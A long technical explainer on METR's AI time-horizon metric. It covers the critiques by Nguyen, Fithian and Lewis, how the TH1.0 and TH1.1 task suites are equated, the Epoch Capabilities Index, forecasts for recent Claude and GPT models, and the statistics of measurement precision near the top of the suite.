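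The table gives an invented example in which an agent's ability grows steadily, by enough every six months to handle one ordinary doubling of task length. In the last column, each doubling between two and 30 minutes adds only a fifth as much difficulty as a doubling elsewhere.

| Month | Horizon if every doubling is equally hard | Horizon with a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
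| 6 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 12 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 4 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 24 | 8 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 30 | 16 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Between months 12 and 18, the horizon in the last column grows about seventeenfold, although the agent doesn't change in any unusual way. At this rate of improvement, getting from three to 30 minutes takes about four months, and getting from 30 minutes to five hours takes about 20 months.

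The flat stretch is compatible with the good fit that Liu and colleagues found for a straight line, because a line can fit well overall and still fit one part of the range poorly. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is almost 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers fewer than four of them. If tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a straight line would still account for about 98% of the variation in the bent curve behind the table's last column.

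It is less clear why the curve is flat there. Errors in the human times could contribute, since a recorded time that is mostly noise cannot predict difficulty. Witkin pointed out that instructions and submission took up much of people's time on short tasks, so recorded times in this range may partly reflect how awkward a task was to set up. But researchers' rough estimates for the long tasks are also noisy, and the curve isn't flat for those tasks. The flat stretch might also be a peculiarity of the short HCAST tasks that METR happened to write, in which case half-hour tasks in general might be noticeably harder for agents than three-minute ones.

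### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two problems with using a horizon to measure capability. One is a lack of *predictiveness*, which means that the time a task takes humans doesn't predict whether an AI will complete it. Suppose one AI has a horizon of four minutes and another has a horizon of 15, but the second does only slightly better than the first on both four-minute and 15-minute tasks. Calling the second AI far more capable would be misleading. The horizons differ nearly fourfold because the success curve is so flat that a small rise in ability moves the 50% crossing a long way.

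The other problem is a lack of *comparability*, where the same multiple of human time represents different amounts of difficulty at different task lengths. If the curve were twice as steep for long tasks as for short ones, human time could still predict difficulty reasonably well everywhere, but equal vertical distances on METR's chart would represent unequal improvements. METR's suite has both problems. Human time predicts difficulty strongly overall but only weakly between two and 30 minutes, so jumps within that range cannot be compared with jumps outside it.

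They propose two plots for checking this. The first shows each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, with the fitted curve and a reference line whose slope is the one at which human time would explain exactly half of the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is much flatter than the line, human time is a weak predictor of difficulty. The second plot shows the predicted success rate at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for successive AI releases. Widely separated lines mean that task length affects the AIs' success. The lines for four and 15 minutes run close together, so an AI's success rates at every length change less when its horizon moves from four to 15 minutes than they do with other jumps on the chart.

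These checks cover only some of the possible problems. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions about the validity of time horizons and assume favourable answers to three: that the tasks represent real work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that the human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. Witkin's objections to the baseliners concern the last assumption, and the recalibration does not answer them.

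### The same chart without minutes

An item response model estimates the agents' abilities first and uses them to estimate horizons. A chart could directly show these abilities, which Nguyen and Fithian call Rasch abilities. One more unit of ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, however long the task takes a human, so the flat stretch does not distort the scale.

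Their chart was almost identical to METR's. They stretched and shifted the abilities to best fit METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, and the result accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's figures. This adjustment guarantees that the overall level and growth agree, but not that each AI's position does. The abilities matched METR's horizons even more closely than the horizons from the same item response model did.

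This happens even though METR set out to measure horizons, because its straight line cannot follow the flat stretch. An AI's position on the line depends on its results for every task from one second to 30 hours, and most of those tasks lie outside that stretch. For an AI near ten minutes, the fit therefore summarizes overall performance well, but the straight line converts that summary into minutes at the wrong rate. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the curve really is bent, the resulting number is still a useful measure of ability but should not be called a time horizon. They add that the match was partly luck, because METR's chart would have tracked neither quantity as well if the curve had been more strongly bent.

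A steady exponential rise in METR's horizons corresponds to a steady linear rise in Rasch ability, and the flat stretch did not create the trend. METR's chart is wrong only in the minutes it gives for a handful of AIs in the middle.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a unit of Rasch ability is not a unit of capability, and that no existing measure of AI has steps of equal size. If that is right, Rasch abilities don't settle the matter. Claiming that progress is accelerating, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale with equal steps, which measurement theorists call an interval scale. Celsius is one, because a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 30 to 40. Calling something "twice as capable" also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has.

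According to Lewis, inferring capability from a measurement takes two steps, first from a score to the ability that produces such scores, and then from that ability to whatever people care about. If both steps roughly preserve order, that is enough to conclude that one model is better than another. Saying how much better requires both steps to preserve distances, which is far more demanding. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would call the first person 50% better.

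The Rasch model does well on the first step. If success rates on a task go from 27% to 50%, then to 73% and then to 88%, each change adds about one logit, which counts as the same gain in ability. The gains are equal because the model assumes a logistic curve, and other curves can fit about as well. Lewis points to a test on the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, where a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted as well as the logistic curve. He considers the choice of curve fairly harmless for the broad trend, as long as every item has a curve of the same shape. If the shapes can differ freely, the data determine only the order of the AI models, and the distances between them become arbitrary.

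Even a perfect Rasch scale would not complete the second step. Its unit is the log-odds of solving the tasks in the suite, which Lewis calls "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates are open to this objection. They measure an AI's progress on METR's 228 tasks, and the relation between that progress and general programming ability could be nonlinear in ways that no analysis of the same tasks would reveal.

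Lewis's argument about time horizons starts with raw scores. The share of METR's tasks that each model completes, plotted against release date, looks much like the logarithm of its horizon, with about six percentage points per doubling of the horizon. Test theory would predict this, because in a Rasch model where everyone takes the same items, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. Raw scores, Rasch abilities and log horizons therefore express nearly the same information, and the exponential appears only when one converts the score into minutes.

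He suspects that the exponential reflects people more than AI. Research on human response times finds that the time a person needs to solve a problem grows roughly exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. An adult who recalls the times tables in a second might need weeks to answer a doctoral mathematics exam question that a good student finishes in an hour, but few would say the student has hundreds of times the adult's mathematical ability. If human time generally works like this, steady progress on any well-spread set of timed tasks would look exponential when measured in minutes of human time.

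Treating the minutes themselves as a measure of capability gives strange results. Lewis uses 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly below METR's January figure, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. By this measure, the 426-minute gain from one version upgrade was a larger advance than all earlier progress in computing. The same happens with any exponential growth. If horizons double every six months, the latest seven months always add more minutes than all the time before.

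METR avoids this absurdity by drawing its chart on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal numbers of doublings. Lewis argues against treating equal numbers of minutes as equal progress, and Nguyen and Fithian show that equal numbers of doublings aren't equal progress either, at least in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Their finding is narrower than Lewis's argument but has much firmer evidence.

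Lewis also suspects that the way METR combined its task sets produced some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The easiest quarter of the suite is mostly single-step SWAA tasks, and most of the rest is HCAST. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. Because a small gain on single steps becomes a large gain on long tasks, steady improvement would seem to speed up as models moved from SWAA to HCAST.

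The recalibration cannot rule this out, because both of its models give every task the same slope. But it makes the flat stretch an unlikely cause of the acceleration, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates allow for that stretch and still follow METR's chart almost exactly. A model with a separate slope for each task, fitted to TH1.1, would be a better test of Lewis's idea. In March, METR called separate slopes a reasonable change that it had not tried.

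How much all this matters depends on the question. A commenter on Lewis's post wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him, and another replied that the straight line of Epoch's index and the exponential of METR's chart express the same progress in different units. Human time is the right unit for predicting when agents will complete week-long software tasks half the time, and that prediction doesn't require a capability scale with equal steps. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation on its own terms, but he objects when someone picks a horizon such as one month and declares that AI will transform the economy when it gets there. The measurements don't support that link, and he would rather argue about specific risks from specific evidence, such as security incidents or insurance premiums.

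### What survives the recalibration

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have risen exponentially. Other analyses that changed different assumptions reached similar results. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted a Bayesian item response model to TH1.1 and, assuming exponential growth, found a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler varied the human times and found that the doubling time barely changed. Moss, like Nguyen and Fithian, treated the human times as exactly known, so none of these analyses covers every source of error at once.

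The curve ends at about 30 hours, the length of the longest of the 228 tasks, so these results cannot show how much harder a 100-hour task is for an agent than a 30-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be hard to add longer tasks, and warned that difficulty might level off again or climb more steeply among them. They wrote that their plots would reveal such a change but the usual checks on a straight-line model would miss it. Kinniment and colleagues published their update six weeks later. It includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

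## Changing the task set in January 2026, and linking to other benchmarks

METR had already changed its task suite once before the November update. On 29 January 2026 it replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1, so all the horizons it had published until then were scores on an old version of the test. Examination boards face the same problem with each new paper and solve it by equating scores between papers. METR instead reran 14 of the 33 models that had TH1.0 horizons. Comparing these models' old and new horizons shows how much the measured growth depends on the choice of tasks.

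### What METR changed

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let an agent pass without doing the work. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Of the 155 tasks that carried over, 115 therefore kept the same definition, and the other 40 may be easier or harder for an agent than before.

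The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which reduced the uncertainty in the horizon estimates for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

METR also switched the software that runs the agents from Vivaria, which it had written in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether this affected scores, METR ran five models on the TH1.0 tasks with both programs. Horizons were about 6% shorter on average under Inspect, ranging from 35% shorter for GPT-4o to 34% longer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better under Vivaria.

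The software therefore seems to explain little of the overall change, though GPT-4o may be an exception. When only the software changed, GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, about as much as it fell in the whole revision.

### How to equate two versions of a test

An examination board can link two exam papers by sharing questions between them or by giving both to the same pupils. The second method is awkward with people, who get tired and learn from the first paper. It suits AI models better, because a model starts each run with no memory of the last one.

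Suppose the board uses shared questions and fits a Rasch model to each paper separately. Each fit sets its own zero, often at the average ability of the pupils who sat that paper, so the two sets of numbers are not yet comparable. Three shared questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the June scale and −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 on the September scale. Since the questions are the same, September's numbers must run 0.4 higher throughout, and the board adds 0.4 to every June ability. This is the mean shift:

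θ(new) = θ(old) + mean b(new) − mean b(old)

A shift is enough only if one unit is the same size on both scales. If the September difficulties were −1.1, 0.4 and 1.9, the gaps between questions would be 1.5 times as wide as in June. The mean-and-sigma method corrects for this as well, using the standard deviation (SD) of the difficulties:

θ(new) = A · θ(old) + B

A = SD of b(new) / SD of b(old)

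B = mean b(new) − A · mean b(old)

In this example A is 1.5 and B is 0.4, so a June ability of 1 becomes 1.9. When the same pupils sit both papers, the board can use the same formulas with the pupils' abilities in place of the difficulties.

Shared questions are useful only if their difficulty stays the same. If a revision guide printed one of the three questions and made it 1.2 units easier, the average difficulty would fall by 0.4, which would cancel the shift in the first example. Boards therefore use many shared questions, choose them to cover the same topics as the full paper, and plot their old difficulties against the new ones. They recheck any question far from the line, and a common rule of thumb on Rasch scales is to investigate those that have moved by more than about 0.3 logits.

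The 115 tasks whose definitions stayed the same make up half of TH1.1 and could serve as shared questions. METR's announcement doesn't plot how difficult these tasks were for AI agents in each suite, but its comparison of Vivaria and Inspect partly checks whether task difficulty changed. Agents did better under Vivaria on 51 tasks and better under Inspect on 31. Only three of these 82 differences were statistically significant, and about four would be expected by chance. With just five models, though, the comparison could miss moderate changes in individual tasks.

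### Fourteen models with two horizons

The 14 rerun agents have results on both the old and new task sets, so they can be used to link the two. METR's announcement lists the old and new horizons for seven of them, and METR's published figures for the other seven are rounded to the nearest minute. The last column gives the change in doublings, calculated as log₂(new horizon / old horizon).

| Model | TH1.0 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Shift (doublings) |
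|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 4 | −0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 3 | −1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 | −0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 | 11 | −0.79 |
| o1-preview | 22 | 19 | −0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 | 20 | −0.58 |
| o1 | 41 | 38 | −0.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
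| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |
| Average | | | −0.32 |

The average shift of −0.32 doublings means horizons became about 20% shorter. This average depends heavily on which models are included. The seven models in the announcement have an average shift of only −0.06, because they include all five models from 2025 but only two of the nine older ones.

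When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the measured time horizons of all nine models from 2023 and 2024 fell, by an average of 37%, and those of all five models from 2025 rose, by an average of 23%. No single adjustment can therefore convert old horizons into new ones. Applying the average shift to Opus 4.5's old horizon would give 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes.

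The mean-and-sigma method can represent a change that differs between weak and strong models. The standard deviation of the log₂ horizons rose from 1.78 to 2.27 doublings, which gives, with h in minutes,

log₂ h(TH1.1) = 1.28 · log₂ h(TH1.0) − 1.64

The two suites agree at about one hour. TH1.1 gives shorter horizons below that point and longer ones above it, so eight minutes on the old suite correspond to less than five on the new one, and four hours to nearly six. The slope is much more stable than the average shift, since the seven models in the announcement give a slope of 1.27.

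METR later measured two more models that already had TH1.0 horizons, which allows a small test of the line. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the line converts 173 minutes to 229, and METR measured 237. For Claude Opus 4.1, it converts 114 minutes to 135, but METR measured 101, so the unconverted figure was closer. The line fits the group reasonably well but can be off by a third for a single model.

A slope above 1 makes progress look faster. METR found that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 on TH1.1, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR describes the first change as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time, and the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

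The selection of models does not explain that change, although METR fitted the two trends to different sets of models. A line fitted to just the 14 models in the table, including those that were not at the frontier, gives a doubling time of 153 days on TH1.0 and 121 days on TH1.1, which is the same 21% reduction.

The new doubling time lies just inside TH1.0's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. The change is still more surprising than that suggests because, as METR points out, the interval describes what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs.

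### Whether human time makes equating unnecessary

Measuring tasks by how long they take people seems to avoid these problems. Both suites give their results in minutes of human time, so a two-hour horizon should mean the same on each. METR could then add tasks at any time, as long as it knew how long they took people.

That would work if agents found new tasks as hard as old tasks of the same length. Suppose an agent passes half of the two-hour tasks in the old suite, and 70% of an equal number of new two-hour tasks that METR adds. Its success rate at two hours rises to 60%. If the same happened at every length, the horizon of an agent with GPT-5's slope of 0.565 per doubling would rise from two hours to about 3.3 hours, even though neither the agent nor the time humans take on any task had changed.

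The reruns test whether METR's suites avoided this. If time and difficulty had kept their old relation, the new horizons would scatter around the old ones, with weak and strong models equally likely to move up or down. The clean split in the table is hard to reconcile with that. The split is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because all the models attempted the same new tasks, and a few unusual tasks could move many horizons together. But such a shift would still be an effect of the tasks, which is what the reruns test for.

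Two models also help to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview attempted the new tasks on the old software, Vivaria, because OpenAI was about to withdraw both models. Their time horizons still fell, by 35% and 14% respectively.

The size of the stretch indicates how the relation changed. Suppose difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time, b = c + k log₂ t. An agent of ability θ then has a horizon given by

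log₂ h = (θ − c) / k

A smaller k spreads the same abilities over a wider range of horizons. The stretch of 1.28 corresponds to a k on TH1.1 that is 1/1.28, or 78%, of its value on TH1.0, so each doubling of human time adds about 22% less difficulty on TH1.1. A straight line is only an approximation. Eight of the nine models that moved down have TH1.1 horizons between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length, so a small change in the tasks can change a horizon a lot.

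METR gives a similar explanation. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule. The revised human times for 26 tasks may also have contributed. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite overall, and it probably is, since it drops faulty tasks and has twice as many long ones. Even so, choosing between the doubling times of 131 and 165 days would require defining the work that the tasks should represent, and METR says it learned from the revision how much that definition matters.

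Researchers can also avoid the conversion step by fitting both suites in one model, which testing specialists call concurrent calibration. The model estimates one difficulty for each task, even if the task appears in both suites, and puts all the abilities on the same scale. Moss similarly merged the TH1.0 and TH1.1 data. The general picture stayed the same, but the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink in the trajectory that a single smooth trend fit poorly. This kind of fit works only if tasks whose definitions changed are treated as new tasks.

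### Models without a second horizon

METR did not rerun 19 models. Some were no longer available, some had been far behind the frontier when they came out, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Leaving out models behind the frontier has little effect on a frontier trend, but without the three oldest models, TH1.1 has no trend from 2019 to 2022.

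To cover the whole period, METR combined the TH1.0 horizons of those three models with the TH1.1 horizons of later ones. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as on TH1.0 alone. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because both fits use the same earliest points, which have the most influence on the slope of a long trend line.

Combining the two scales can also distort growth where they meet. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds on TH1.0. The first GPT-4's horizon was nine times as long when measured on TH1.0, but only about six times as long when measured on TH1.1. Using the TH1.1 figure therefore makes growth up to GPT-4 look slower and growth after it look faster. METR noticed that the combined trend was slightly less straight than the old one.

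The equating line cannot fill this gap, because it would turn GPT-2's horizon of two seconds into a quarter of a second, although METR neither added nor removed any of the single-step tasks on which that horizon depends. The two scales probably agree for very short horizons, diverge for those of several minutes and cross again near an hour. Confirming this would require rerunning the old models, which becomes harder as developers withdraw them. Anyone who expects to change a benchmark's tasks therefore has a reason to keep a few old models running.

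### The same unit on different tests

TH1.0 and TH1.1 are versions of one test and share most of their tasks. Two tests with different content can at most be linked, even if both report results in hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, and finds a horizon of 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure. For o1-preview, it finds 6.2 hours, almost 19 times METR's figure of about 20 minutes. No single conversion factor fits both models, although WeirdML horizons also grow exponentially, doubling about every five months.

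According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time can therefore vary greatly in difficulty for an agent, depending on the domain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index starts from the linking problem. Developers and testers run each model on only a few benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way to put all these results on one scale. They treat each benchmark as a single item:

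score of model m on benchmark b = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

This is the same two-parameter model, but it uses average scores instead of passes and failures on single questions. C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve.

Models that have taken several benchmarks join the scale together. Take two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1, and three models:

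- Model P scores 27% on benchmark A and never takes B.
- Model Q scores 73% on A and 27% on B.
- Model R scores 73% on B and never takes A.

An agent that scores 27% on a benchmark has a capability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and an agent that scores 73% has a capability one unit above it. Suppose P scores 27% on benchmark A and Q scores 73%. If A's difficulty is set to zero, P's capability is −1 and Q's is 1. Q scores 27% on benchmark B, so B's difficulty is 2. R scores 73% on B, so R's capability is 3. P and R can therefore be placed four units apart even though they took no benchmark in common.

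R's position relative to P depends entirely on Q. If B consists of image puzzles and Q is bad with images, Q's low score makes B look harder than it is, and R's capability is overestimated. If Q had scored 50% on B, R's estimated capability would be 2. When many models share benchmarks, such quirks partly average out, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

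The index now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability. A benchmark's slope affects how wide a range of capability it can measure. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model's expected score climbs from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and needs about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but over a shorter range.

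Unlike METR, Epoch can add a hard new benchmark without rerunning GPT-4, provided that enough models have taken both the new benchmark and older ones. But many of the scores come from outside sources that used different software for different models, so they may partly reflect the software. Another weakness, which Ho and colleagues note, is that arbitrarily dividing one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, although the underlying results would be the same.

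Using a single scale also means assuming that models that do well on one benchmark do well on others, which is true to a fair extent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. But the exceptions follow a pattern, with several Claude models doing better on software problems than the index predicts and worse on tests with images.

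### What the index gives up

The data determine only the relative positions on the scale, so Epoch AI fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but readers cannot tell from the score what the model could do.

Ho and colleagues suggest reading distances on the scale as multiples of a familiar one, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on individual benchmarks. Human performance could serve as another reference. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* adds several levels of human performance to a scale of this kind, but calls putting people and AIs on one axis "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It then gives every test taker four separate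 abilities.

Some questions can be answered without a unit such as minutes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines both the index and METR's horizons and finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. In their own data, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward. These figures support the view that progress sped up, and errors in METR's human times could not have produced them. But they can't be used to choose between doubling times of 165 and 131 days, because calculating a doubling time requires horizons measured in minutes.

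### Horizons predicted from the index

To get minutes, Ho and colleagues linked their capability scores to METR's horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizon. On their original scale, with the horizon in minutes,

h = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on that scale, which corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours. Claude Opus 4, at 2.26, has a predicted time horizon of 43 minutes, half of what METR measured on TH1.0. Even so, the combined score was a better guide to time horizons than most single benchmarks, which accounted for a median of 62% of the variation.

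Any peculiarities in the horizons used to fit the link affect its results. Ho and colleagues used horizons from METR's original work. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into a doubling time of about four months. If TH1.1 stretches the scale by a factor of 1.28, the same progress on the same benchmarks converts into a doubling time of just over three months. A link therefore needs refitting whenever one of the tests changes.

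METR takes weeks to measure a model, so there is some demand for quick predictions. In February 2026 an independent forecaster predicted horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published either. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's index, refitted it on ten difficult or agentic benchmarks, and linked it to METR's horizons for eight recent models, giving more weight to the more capable models.

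Of the two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex had scores on three of the benchmarks and Opus 4.6 on four, but they shared only Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex led 65% to 63%. The fit nevertheless put Opus far ahead, largely because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, which the index rated the hardest benchmark. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published their most flattering results and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

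Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Its results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems on which Codex had a score, look harder. After a refit, Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini led with a predicted 11 hours. Adding one model had reversed the order of Opus and Codex, even though their own scores were unchanged, because so few models connected the newest benchmarks to the rest of the scale.

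METR first published 50% horizons of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, as akimakimov (2026) recorded in *AGI Progress Journal* on 20 February. METR had been fitting its curves with a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the horizons of strong models. On 3 March it removed the penalty. Because only the analysis changed, METR could refit every model's existing runs without equating. This lowered the estimates to just under 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

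Against the corrected figures, the forecaster's estimate was 27% too low for Opus and about 40% too high for Codex. Neither error is large compared with METR's 95% intervals, which run from about five to 66 hours for Opus and from three to 14 hours for Codex. The models' ranking is a better test, since METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat less uncertain than single horizons. The refit ranked Opus last of the three models, but METR found its horizon to be about twice that of Codex and of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came in at just under six hours.

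In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) later fitted the same kind of link with more data, using developer-reported benchmark scores for 19 models. For 14 recent models, the fit accounted for 97.7% of the variation in log horizon. Opus 4.6 was still an outlier, with a fitted value of about nine hours, possibly because Anthropic had trained it specifically for long autonomous work, which a general index would only partly reflect.

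Donahue also found that the same model's position on the scale differed by six to 11 points depending on whether developers or third parties reported its scores, so the two kinds of score could not be mixed. On the fitted line, a horizon doubles about every 11 points, so switching from one kind to the other would change a model's predicted horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next and stronger model, the fit to recent models predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours. Six differently shaped curves fitted to all 19 models gave predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, a wide range because Mythos scored higher than any model in the data. METR later estimated its horizon as "likely at least 16 hours". TH1.1 is unreliable above 16 hours, so the prediction remains largely untested. Adding benchmarks from elsewhere would not have helped much. Anthropic calculates a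 similar index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and reported that few of them were hard enough to place Mythos precisely.

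## Too few hard tasks: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, about twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its lower end equals the estimated horizon of Opus 4.5, and its upper end is more than double the length of the longest task in TH1.1. METR had expanded the suite as recently as January, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already calls the suite nearly saturated.

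The suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not solve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. If it solved the other ten half the time on average, its success rate on all 19 would be 47%, roughly what a 12-hour horizon predicts. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March she guessed more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The count of solved tasks is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

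When an ordinary benchmark has too few hard questions, models' scores bunch together. Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from law to astronomy, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and since 2024 all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%. A time horizon has no maximum score, so it can keep rising even when an agent no longer fails any tasks. The main sign that a time-horizon benchmark has too few hard tasks is a wider confidence interval.

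### How much one task adds

Test designers measure what a question contributes to a score by its *information*. On METR's curve, one attempt at a task adds the following information about an agent's log₂ horizon:

I = β² p (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted success rate and β is the slope of the curve. The standard error of the log₂ horizon is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as the result becomes predictable, so a task that an agent is almost certain to pass adds little information.

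The table applies the formula to an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.57, which is about GPT-5's.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success | Information | Tasks needed to equal one 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 0.081 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 76% | 0.060 | 1.4 |
| 45 minutes | 91% | 0.027 | 3 |
| 11 minutes | 97% | 0.010 | 8 |
| 3 minutes | 99% | 0.003 | 24 |

The 66 single-step SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less, together add less information about this agent than one 12-hour task. METR found that leaving them out changes horizons by less than 10%.

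Suppose the suite has 31 tasks close to the agent's horizon, and each counts once. The total information is 31 × 0.081, or 2.5, so the standard error is 0.63 doublings. The 95% interval is then ±1.24 doublings (1.96 standard errors), or a factor of about 2.4 either way. With six tasks, the standard error is 1.43 doublings and the factor is about 7. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those are 16 hours or more, so precision falls quickly once a horizon passes the 8-to-16-hour range.

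This calculation treats the slope as known and the tasks as unrelated. It also overstates the precision of the estimate for Opus 4.6, whose success rate falls more gradually with task length than GPT-5's. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, and therefore a slope of about 0.41. At that slope, each task provides only half as much information, and 31 tasks determine the horizon only to within a factor of 3.3, though tasks shorter than eight hours also add some information. METR's published interval extends from a factor of 2.3 below the estimate to a factor of 5.5 above it.

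### Why the interval reaches further up than down

An agent's successes on long tasks rule out a short horizon and its failures rule out a long one, but near the top of the suite there are many successes and few failures. If the 31 tasks all took eight hours and the slope were again 0.57, an agent that passed 15 would have a horizon of 7.4 hours, and one more pass would raise it to 8.7. An agent that passed 29 would have a horizon of 207 hours, and one more pass would raise it to 500. If it passed all 31, the formula would give no finite horizon.

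METR calculates its intervals with a method called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, some more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks and attempts within them the same way. It refits the horizon to each redrawn suite, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each family is missing from about 37% of the redrawn suites. If an agent's clear failures on long tasks all came from three of the 79 families, about 5% of the redrawn suites would contain none of those failures, and the horizons fitted to those suites could be enormous. Since only 2.5% of the results lie above the interval, those suites would determine its upper end.

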